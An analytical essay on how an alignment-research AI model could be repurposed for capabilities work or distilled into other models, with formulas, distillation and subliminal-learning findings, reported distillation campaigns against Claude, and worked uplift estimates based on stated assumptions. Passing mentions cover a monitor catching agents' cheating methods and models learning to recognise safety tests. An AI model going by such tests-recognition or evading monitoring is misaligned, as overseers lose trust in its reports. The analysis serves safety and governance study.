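If the company started using the alignment harness to optimise a capabilities score on GPUs it still records as safety computing, the published safety share of its computing would stay the same. An evaluator would have to look at a sample of the jobs to detect the repurposing.

Access rules would show how easy it is to repurpose the model. An evaluator could ask who outside the alignment team can run it or copy its harness, who must approve that access, and whether the company logs it. Approval means little if it comes from the executive responsible for releasing the next model. The evaluator could also ask whether restrictions on the company's general models apply to the alignment-research model. If they don't, researchers may turn to it for capabilities work once the company restricts the others, much as OpenAI's researchers seem to have moved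 from Astra to other models.

The most direct sign is who sets the model's objectives. Whoever can change the score in the harness, or order further training, can repurpose the model. An evaluator could list the scores the model was used to improve this quarter and a year ago, and ask which team requested each one. If a growing share of the requests comes from the teams that train the company's general models, repurposing has probably begun, even if the company has never announced it.

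## Judging what distillation passes to other systems

An evaluator who checks only which scores a model is being used to improve would miss distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. An alignment-research model could be the teacher while doing only alignment research, because the student needs only a record of its work. The student's owner, whether the same developer or a rival, could then use the student for capabilities research.

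### How distillation works

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible answer. For a language model, the possible answers are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. Suppose the teacher has to continue "The capital of Australia is" and gives 90% to Canberra, 9% to Sydney and 1% to Melbourne. The student could learn that the answer is Canberra from a correct label alone, but the probabilities also show that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) attributes the method's value to this kind of extra information.

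The teacher first produces a score z_i for each possible token i. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i(z; T) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

T is the *temperature*. At T = 1 these are the teacher's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T flattens them so that the less likely answers have more influence on the student. At T = 2, the figures for the three cities become about 70%, 22% and 7%. The student computes its own probabilities at the same temperature, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss. *KDExplainer* (2021) gives the standard form, to which the 2015 paper's correction adds the factor T²:

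L = α · CE(y, p(z_s; 1)) + (1 − α) · T² · KL(p(z_t; T) ‖ p(z_s; T)).

The first term, the cross-entropy CE, is large when the student gives a low probability to the correct token y. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The subscripts s and t stand for student and teacher, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The factor T² keeps the second term from weakening as the temperature T rises, because that term's effect on the parameters shrinks roughly as 1/T².

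It is simpler to fine-tune the student on text that the teacher has written. If the teacher answers a prompt x with the tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, the loss is

L = −Σ_k log p_student(y_k | x, y_1, …, y_{k−1}).

The student learns to assign a higher probability to each token the teacher wrote. This conveys the same information less efficiently. If the teacher completes the sentence about Australia 100 times, it will write "Sydney" about nine times, so the student can learn the 9% probability from the text alone, but only with many samples.

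Matching probabilities requires the teacher's scores, which its owner can read but customers usually can't see in full. Fine-tuning needs only text, and the most useful text is often a *reasoning trace*, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. For a research model, the trace might show how the model diagnosed a failed training run, while the answer would give only the corrected setting.

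A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the student then learns from those grades through reinforcement learning. This matters for an alignment-research model because part of its job is finding flaws in other models' work. A model that critiques safety research well may also grade code or experimental plans well.

### What the student learns

Early results suggested that student models learned little of substance from a teacher model's text. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that open models trained to imitate ChatGPT improved in style, persona and instruction following, but fell short on facts, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing these shortfalls. The paper concludes that a company could protect its lead by building a stronger base model, but that a rival with an equally good base model could easily copy the behaviour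 of the company's model.

Student models have since learned much more from reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same base model reached 47.0% when trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher.

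Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues used far less data in *s1* (2025). They fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Making the model think for longer raised the score to 56.7%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain from fine-tuning was seven problems. The choice of questions also mattered, as training on 1,000 chosen at random gave a score of 36.7%.

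A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the student model probably had most of the knowledge already and learned to use it in a long chain of reasoning. That would also fit the 2023 result, since student models then had weaker base models with less knowledge to use. A rival that already has a strong base model may therefore need only a small number of transcripts.

The closest evidence on research skill comes from Gao and colleagues, who got a large gain by fine-tuning a small model on other AI models' recorded sessions. They distilled capabilities research itself and used no alignment-research model. The August alignment study can't add evidence here because its rules banned copying from stronger models.

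It is less clear whether transcripts on one subject improve a student at another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company's own research found that they can. Students trained on a frontier model's transcripts gained dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the transcripts contained little about those subjects, which Anthropic attributes to the transfer of general reasoning. If that is right, removing everything about capabilities research from an alignment-research model's transcripts wouldn't make them harmless. But Anthropic gives no scores or data sizes for this research, and it has a commercial interest in portraying distillation as dangerous.

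Anthropic also says its safeguards do not transfer to the student model. If a developer trained its alignment-research model to refuse capabilities work, a rival's student model might learn the research skills without the refusals.

### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits from text that seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything but numbers, fine-tune a student on about 10,000 of the remaining examples, and ask it for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student says "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

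A teacher can pass a preference to a student through numbers only if both start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because the preference shifts the teacher's choice of numbers in a way that depends on the teacher's internal structure, and training on those numbers produces the same preference only in a student with nearly the same structure. Shuffling the numbers within each answer stops the transfer.

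The trait seems to correspond largely to a single direction in the model's internal activity. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, and nearly all of the effect disappeared. Adding the direction to a model with no instruction about the trait was enough to produce the effect. Related traits can also transfer, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found with 30 colour preferences.

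Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the model and leaving its original parameters unchanged. With the best size of addition they tried, a Qwen model went from naming wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training to 50.4% afterwards. When they removed the standard opening instruction used in training, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect weakened when the addition was very small or very large, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

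These experiments transmitted preferences, which are very different from research skill, so they are weak evidence that a student model could get better at research by training on lists of numbers. They matter more for safety within one company. If an alignment-research model and a product share a base model, the product might pick up an unwanted trait from the research model through data that looks clean. A rival's model with a different base would probably not pick up the trait.

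### A student's baseline

Distillation provides marginal uplift if the student gains more from the alignment-research model's outputs than from those of general models its owner could use instead. A fair test would train copies of the same student with the same computing budget, one on the best general model's outputs, one on the alignment-research model's, and others on mixtures of the two. The mixtures would show whether a narrow set of transcripts from the alignment-research model fills a gap in the general model's outputs.

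Suppose a rival's student model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of capabilities research, and 48 after training on 20,000 reasoning traces from the best general model available commercially. The scores in this example are invented.

In the first case, the alignment-research model is that same general model in an alignment harness, and its transcripts are all criticisms of safety tests. A student trained only on these transcripts scores 43, a gain of three points. The best mixture of these and the general model's transcripts gives 48.5, so the marginal uplift over using the general model's transcripts alone is only half a point. The rival could already get nearly everything useful in the alignment transcripts from the general model.

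In the second case, the alignment-research model is built on a much stronger general model that the developer hasn't released. The developer lets outside safety researchers use the alignment-research model, and a rival obtains 20,000 of its reasoning traces. The traces record how the model planned alignment experiments, wrote the code and found out why runs had failed.

| What the rival trains its student on | Score | Marginal uplift |
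|---|---|---|
| Traces from the best general model on sale | 48 | 0 |
| The best mixture with narrow alignment transcripts | 48.5 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning traces from the stronger, unreleased model | 57 | 9 |
| The stronger model's answers without its reasoning | 50 | 2 |

Both streams of transcripts are about alignment, but the second adds 18 times as much because it comes from a stronger model and includes the reasoning behind a wide range of research tasks. Hiding the reasoning would remove most of the uplift in this example. The uplift would disappear once the developer started selling the stronger general model, if that model's traces were as useful and the rival could collect them.

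### The developer's own products

Distillation is easiest for the developer, which has the teacher model's output probabilities and full reasoning, as well as a record of which experiments worked. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

The developer also has the strongest alternative teacher, its own best general model. In the second example, the developer would gain almost no uplift if its capabilities team could collect similar traces directly from the unreleased general model. The alignment harness might produce better sessions, and training on them could teach a student to work well without the harness, but the capabilities team could use that harness too. A larger uplift would have to come from specialised training or from the alignment team's private logs.

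A model can be a useful teacher for a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, made the stronger Opus 4.8 checkpoint safer. An alignment-research model could similarly help train the developer's next general model, for instance by catching errors in its training data.

An alignment-research model's capabilities might pass to other systems without anyone deciding to repurpose it. A team collecting data for the next general model could include the alignment team's logs because they are high-quality records of technical work. Including them would cost the developer almost nothing, so even a small uplift would make it worthwhile. An evaluator who checked only who sets the alignment-research model's objectives would miss this, and would also need to check what went into the next model's training data.

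A developer can prevent this by keeping the logs out of general training. That might also help its safety work, since a model trained on detailed records of safety tests could learn to recognise the tests. The developer would lose some useful data, but probably not much if its general model can produce similar sessions on other subjects.

### Rivals collecting outputs

A rival without the weights needs access to the model's outputs to distill it. If only the developer's staff can use the model, the rival would need a leak or theft to get those outputs. If the developer sells access, the rival may be able to collect them on a large scale.

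Anthropic's 2026 accounts of the distillation of Claude give an idea of that scale. In February the company accused three Chinese AI companies of using more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models without permission. By September it had identified further campaigns by seven companies and given counts for five of them. The counts cover periods of different lengths.

| Company | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account | Period of the September count |
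|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | None reported | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | – |

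The seventh company was SenseTime, which also had no count. Anthropic had already told two US senators in a June letter that Alibaba's figure was 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. That period overlaps with the one covered by the September count, so the two figures can't be added.

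The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the students learned. Muennighoff and colleagues got a large gain from 1,000 traces, and many of the exchanges Anthropic counted weren't new training examples. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic reports no before-and-after scores for any of the companies' models. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's more cautious view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies get close to American performance with far less computing power.

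The accused companies have said little in public. Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026) reports that CNN asked the three companies named in February for comment, and that DeepSeek had not publicly answered similar accusations from OpenAI. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic also named in September. He calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the leading company.

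According to a Reuters investigation published in The Standard as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials gave a similar defence in talks with the US Commerce Department in July. They called distillation a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Music Business Worldwide notes that Anthropic is itself fighting lawsuits for training Claude on copyrighted lyrics, which the company defends as fair use.

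The detailed counts come only from Anthropic. The critics may be right that distillation is normal and that Anthropic benefits from the accusations, since it sells Claude and supports tighter controls on chip exports to China, but neither point shows that the counts are wrong. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies two days before Anthropic's September publication.

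How the companies chose their teacher models is the most useful part of these accounts for judging an alignment-research model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity material from Claude Fable but gave up because of that model's safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. A rival would therefore probably ignore an alignment-research model that was no stronger than the general models on sale, unless its protections were weaker. A developer could make such a model an attractive teacher by giving outside safety researchers unusually open access, with the model's full reasoning visible.

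Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which aren't available to the general public. Restricting access seems to help, though Anthropic may have missed some attempts. Anthropic also has Claude summarise its reasoning before responding, which makes collected transcripts less useful for training. An alignment researcher may need the full reasoning to find out whether a model is being deceptive, so the same protection would reduce the usefulness of an alignment-research model more.

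A rival also needs distillation less if it can use a general model directly. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement-learning environments and advance research on model architecture. Alibaba's baseline should include that help, along with any training data it collected.

Distillation mostly helps a rival catch up. In a 2024 project described by The Standard, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples for training a Qwen model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Even so, a rival that catches up sooner may press the leading developer to move faster.

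### Readers of papers, code and data

If a developer publishes a cheaper training method that its alignment-research model discovered, other companies can use the method without distilling the model or even having access to it. A student model trained on the alignment-research model's transcripts might never learn the method if the transcripts predate the discovery.

The marginal uplift from publication depends on how soon readers would have made the discovery themselves. Suppose a published method cuts training costs by 2% and other companies would have found it after six months. Each company saves 2% for those six months, and after that the uplift from publication is zero. The whole field moves slightly faster, but none of these companies gains a lead over another. For a narrow finding, such as a better way to detect one kind of deception, the effect on capabilities may be close to zero.

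Published code has a similar effect. Readers can run the harnesses from the April and August studies with a general model to produce their own transcripts. The code gives them a way to generate training data, but its quality still depends on which model they can use.

Releasing the transcripts themselves is different, because readers can immediately use them to train a student. If the transcripts contain full reasoning from a stronger, unreleased model, publication would let any reader get the nine-point uplift from the example above, and the developer couldn't withdraw it later. A developer could publish the method, code and results but keep the raw transcripts private. This would make the research harder to check, since reading the agents' records is how the August study's monitor caught methods that had cheated. Letting outside reviewers read the transcripts without copying them would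 preserve much of that check.

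## Estimating the added risk: worked cases

Repurposing and distillation add risk only if AI systems become more capable sooner than they would have anyway. To estimate the added risk, an analyst has to convert a capability lead into time and then ask what people could have done with that time.

### From a lead to a speed-up

A model that does some research tasks three times as fast as people won't make research as a whole three times as fast, because the rest of the work still goes at its old pace. Suppose a project takes 100 days without AI and a model can help with 30 of them. If it gets through that part three times as fast, the 30 days shrink to 10 and the project takes 80 days. The research then goes 100/80, or 1.25, times as fast. In general,

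S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s),

where f is the share of research work that the model speeds up, s is the factor by which it does so, and S is the overall speed-up compared with research without AI. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it in practice, according to The Next Web. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became the constraint.

Over T months, the marginal uplift is

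T × (S_m − S_b),

where S_m is the speed-up with the repurposed model and S_b is the speed-up under the baseline. The result is in months of progress at the pace of research without AI.

Suppose the developer's general model speeds up 30% of research threefold, so S_b is 1.25. If the alignment-research model speeds up the same 30% fourfold, S_m is 1.29, and six months of repurposing add as much progress as 0.24 months of unassisted research. The developer could make the same extra progress with its general model in about six more days, because it already works at 1.25 times the unassisted pace. Even if a model reduced the time for that 30% to zero, S would only reach 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43.

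If the alignment-research model can also help with 60% of research instead of 30%, S_m is 1.82 and the gain is 3.4 months, which puts the developer about 2.7 calendar months ahead. A model that helps with work the general model can't do is therefore worth far more than one that is somewhat faster at the same work.

Both gains shrink if the baseline catches up. If the developer's next general model matches the alignment-research model after two months, the smaller gain falls to 0.08 months and the larger one to 1.1. If the new model catches up only partly, speeding up the same 60% of research but only by a factor of three, S_b rises to 1.67 after two months and the total gain over six months is 1.7 months.

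### Evidence for f and s

METR's assessment gives an idea of how high a leading developer's baseline now is. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that, since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, S is about 1.7. S could be somewhat higher, since Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025.

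Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If s is 12, an S of 1.7 implies f is only about 0.45. If the staff overestimated threefold and s is 4, f is about 0.55. The self-reported figure had doubled since Claude Mythos 5, but with f at 0.45, doubling s from 6 to 12 raises S only from 1.6 to 1.7.

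Anthropic was more cautious in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, which reports that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. An S of 1.7 is consistent with that. On 10 November, however, the company told US regulators that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, stated that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

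METR suspects that Anthropic could have reached this conclusion earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outside experts had also guessed low. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A baseline taken from such a forecast would have been too low.

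Evidence from a real training problem suggests a lower s for AI systems working alone. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each to improve on the 78th record, and they made only small contributions. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that human contributors need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% improvement.

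Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent on such a problem to a robot that helps pick apples but so far gets only the low-hanging fruit. On this view, s might be very high until the agent has found the easy improvements, and then drop. In that case, a short test on a problem nobody has optimised would overstate what the model adds over six months. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, though people there were choosing the problems and doing much of the work.

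### Is computing power the bottleneck?

The main dispute about f is over experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If researchers already have more ideas than they can test, a model that supplies more ideas will mostly add to the number waiting to be tested.

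Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace experimental computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic. METR's finding is probably the best evidence available, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

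The formula for S leans towards one side of this dispute. It assumes that faster work on one part of research can't make up for slow work on another. But a researcher with more time to think might design one good experiment in place of three bad ones. If labour can replace computing power more easily, a better formula might be

S = s^f.

This is the same kind of power law used in the earlier comparison of Anthropic's and Redwood's estimates. With f at 0.3, raising s from 3 to 4 now moves S from 1.39 to 1.52, and the gain over six months is 0.75 months instead of 0.24. S also no longer has a ceiling. An analyst who can't settle the dispute could report both results.

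Computing power may limit the value of discoveries as well as the rate at which researchers make them. Some training methods pay off only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme model of this, in which capabilities C depend on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

C = min(A, T) × T.

Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more chips. A repurposed model could then make many discoveries in six months without bringing the next generation of AI systems any closer. Other improvements have a natural limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its possible efficiency, researchers can at most double its speed, however good their tools are. Both limits make the uplift smaller than the formula gives and are hard to see in a short test on small models.

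### The probability of repurposing, and distillation

So far the calculation assumes that the developer does repurpose the model. Let r be the probability that it does, which depends on its commercial incentive. Let d be the probability that it leaves the model on alignment research but trains another model on its outputs, and let S_d be the speed-up with that student model. Then

expected uplift = r × T_m × (S_m − S_b) + d × T_d × (S_d − S_b).

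T_m is the number of months the repurposed model stays ahead of the baseline, and T_d is the same for the student, which arrives later.

Adding the full value of distillation to the full value of repurposing would count some progress twice, since a student and its teacher tend to find the same improvements. The formula avoids this because d covers only the outcomes in which the developer doesn't repurpose the model. If the developer both distills and repurposes the model, whatever the student adds belongs in S_m.

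A rival's student needs a separate calculation that uses the rival's own baseline. Adding the rival's months to the developer's would be a mistake, because two companies making the same advance move the most capable AI systems forward only once. Findings that the alignment team has already made belong in S_b.

### Four cases

All the inputs in the four cases below are assumptions. In each case, the developer's best alternative speeds up half of its research sixfold, which makes S_b about 1.71, close to the figure implied by METR's assessment. Each case covers at most six months. In cases with a student model, the student arrives halfway through the lead and captures half of it, so distillation is worth a quarter as much as repurposing.

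| Case | Research the model speeds up | S_m | Lead lasts | Uplift if repurposed | r | d | Expected uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model in a public harness | 50%, sevenfold | 1.75 | 0.5 months | 0.02 months | 90% | 0% | 0.02 months |
| Public model fine-tuned on private alignment work | 52%, sevenfold | 1.80 | 6 months | 0.54 months | 50% | 30% | 0.31 months |
| Unreleased model stronger than any alternative | 60%, tenfold | 2.17 | 4 months | 1.84 months | 70% | 10% | 1.33 months |
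| Narrow model below the frontier | 2%, threefold, used alongside the general model | 1.75 | 6 months | 0.24 months | 30% | 10% | 0.08 months |

At the developer's baseline pace, the expected uplift is less than a day for the public harness, about five days for the fine-tuned model, 24 days for the unreleased model and one day for the narrow model.

The public harness adds almost no uplift because the capabilities team can install it too, which takes two weeks in this case. The expected uplift depends mostly on this delay and hardly at all on the probability of repurposing, which is already high. It would rise to 0.19 months if the capabilities team somehow went six months without the harness.

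In the fine-tuned case, the developer's best general model is the public model that was fine-tuned. The private training makes that model a little faster at work it could already do and lets it help with another 2% of research, which accounts for about 60% of the gain. If the training let the model help with 55% of research in total, the expected uplift would double to 0.61 months. If it didn't extend the range of research at all, the uplift would be 0.12 months. The probability of repurposing matters less, since raising it from 30% to 70% increases the expected uplift from 0.20 to 0.42 months. The developer would learn most by testing the fine-tuned model on tasks at which the general model fails.

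A developer's strongest unreleased model is normally part of its own baseline, so the third case can arise only if the alignment team is allowed to use a model that the capabilities team is not. Anthropic recently created a brief version of this situation. The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* describes an experimental rule that bars the company from using a new frontier model to research more powerful ones for the first 14 days after training it, but exempts safety research. If someone broke the rule and used a model with the lead assumed here for capabilities research for the whole 14 days, the company would gain about four days.

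With a four-month lead, f has by far the largest effect on the expected uplift, which is 0.30 months when f is 50% and 2.87 months when f is 70%. Doubling s from 10 to 20 with f at 60% raises the expected uplift only from 1.33 to 1.77 months.

The narrow model is worse than the general model at nearly everything, but it can help with 2% of research that the general model can't speed up. The developer would use both, so the calculation has three parts:

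S_m = 1/(0.48 + 0.50/6 + 0.02/3) = 1.75.

Tripling the speed of this 2% saves slightly more time than speeding up half of all research sevenfold instead of sixfold. The result depends mostly on how much the two models' abilities overlap. If the narrow model opens up 5% of research instead of 2%, the expected uplift is 0.20 months, and if it opens up nothing new, the uplift is zero.

Single values like these make the estimates look more certain than they are. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each input, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random combinations of inputs and reports the spread of the results. The average uplift can also differ from the uplift calculated from single values. If f for the unreleased model is equally likely to be 50%, 60% or 70%, the average expected uplift is 1.50 months, compared with 1.33 at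 60%, because S rises faster at higher values of f. A simulation should link r to the size of the lead, since the incentive to repurpose tends to rise with it.

### Why earlier capabilities count as risk

If the same AI systems arrive a month earlier, people have a month less to prepare for them. This does little harm if all the preparation can speed up too, but some of it can't. For example, a faster capabilities team doesn't shorten a year-long study of a model's users. It also doesn't speed up passing a law, which takes a year in many countries, or building the equipment governments would need to check whether other countries are keeping to an agreement on AI, which also takes a year.

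Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, is most concerned about the period in which AI systems go from roughly human-level to far above it. Researchers can learn what goes wrong with one generation of AI and apply the lessons to the next only if the generations are far enough apart. Lermen also estimates that ten thousand automated researchers might produce about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people reading full-time get through about 100 million words a day. More AI labour widens that gap unless people rely on AI-written summaries, in which case they need to know whether the system writing them is trustworthy.

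Anthropic's decisions in late 2026 show that a leading developer thinks weeks matter. Mediafax's *Anthropic pune frână lansării modelelor avansate de AI* reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to allow six more weeks for changes in staffing and technology. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and planned to move more than 100 others. Reassigned employees need time to learn their new jobs, however many AI agents work with them. If Anthropic repurposed a model like the unreleased one in the table for four months, it would get ahead by about 33 days, more than three-quarters of the six weeks the delay was meant to provide.

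### The alignment work that doesn't get done

Repurposing can also displace alignment research that the model would otherwise have done. Suppose a developer expects its next generation of AI in 12 months, and its alignment-research model makes alignment work go 1.5 times as fast. By the time the next generation arrives, the developer will have made as much alignment progress as it would have made in 18 months without the model. Suppose instead that the developer repurposes the model for the first six months, and the next generation arrives in 10 months as a result. Alignment work then goes at the unassisted pace for six months and at 1.5 times that pace for the remaining four, which adds up to 12 months of progress instead of 18.

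The developer has lost a third of its alignment progress. Half of the loss comes from having two fewer months, and half from the work the model didn't do. If the capabilities team had run a copy on its own computing power, the alignment team would have kept its model and lost only the three months of progress due to the earlier deadline. An estimate of capabilities alone would be the same in both cases.

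The lost alignment work matters most when the model is very good at alignment research. If automation speeds up capabilities research much more than alignment research, as Lermen expects, the developer may lose fairly little alignment progress by moving the model to capabilities research, but capabilities research gains so much that the balance between the two fields gets worse. Better AI systems could later make up some of the lost alignment work, but not the part that depended on studying the current generation before the next one arrived.

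### Do small accelerations matter?

Someone could accept all of these calculations and still not worry about most of the cases. The confidence interval in METR's assessment runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace, a difference of almost eight months of progress over six months. An expected uplift of 0.02 or 0.31 months is far too small to notice within that uncertainty, and decisions about chips, hiring and release dates will probably have a larger effect.

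Cunningham and colleagues' model helps show when this reply works. An improvement in AI has two opposing effects on later research. It makes further improvements harder to find, since researchers have used up one of the easier ones, but it also provides better AI systems to look for them. A temporary head start shrinks over time if the first effect is stronger and grows if the second is. When it grows, AI progress can keep accelerating even with no additional staff or computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues call a *self-sustaining acceleration*.

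Self-sustaining acceleration in AI capabilities requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1. The first is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put this at about 1, because they estimate that both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how strongly capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency, which they put at about 6.5 on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how much research effort rises with each point on the index, which must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

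Their rough estimate for that last quantity is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is equivalent to 9% growth per point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold. But they expect the value to rise as models improve, and the staff's self-reported gain has since tripled to about twelvefold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

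If the feedback is still well below the threshold, the five-day lead from the fine-tuned model would gradually shrink. Close to the threshold, the lead would last much longer, and above it, the lead would grow. So an uplift that was harmless in 2025 could matter in 2027, even if the initial lead were the same.

An acceleration might also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in the near term for tasks that are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than for AI capabilities in general. This would limit the effect on the wider economy but not necessarily the risk, because finding flaws in software is also easy to check and progress could later spread to other abilities.

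A developer that considers a small acceleration harmless could offset it by delaying its next training run by the same number of days. For the fine-tuned model, the delay would be less than a week. It would restore the lost calendar time but not the alignment work the model would have done, and it would work only if rivals didn't use the wait to get further ahead.
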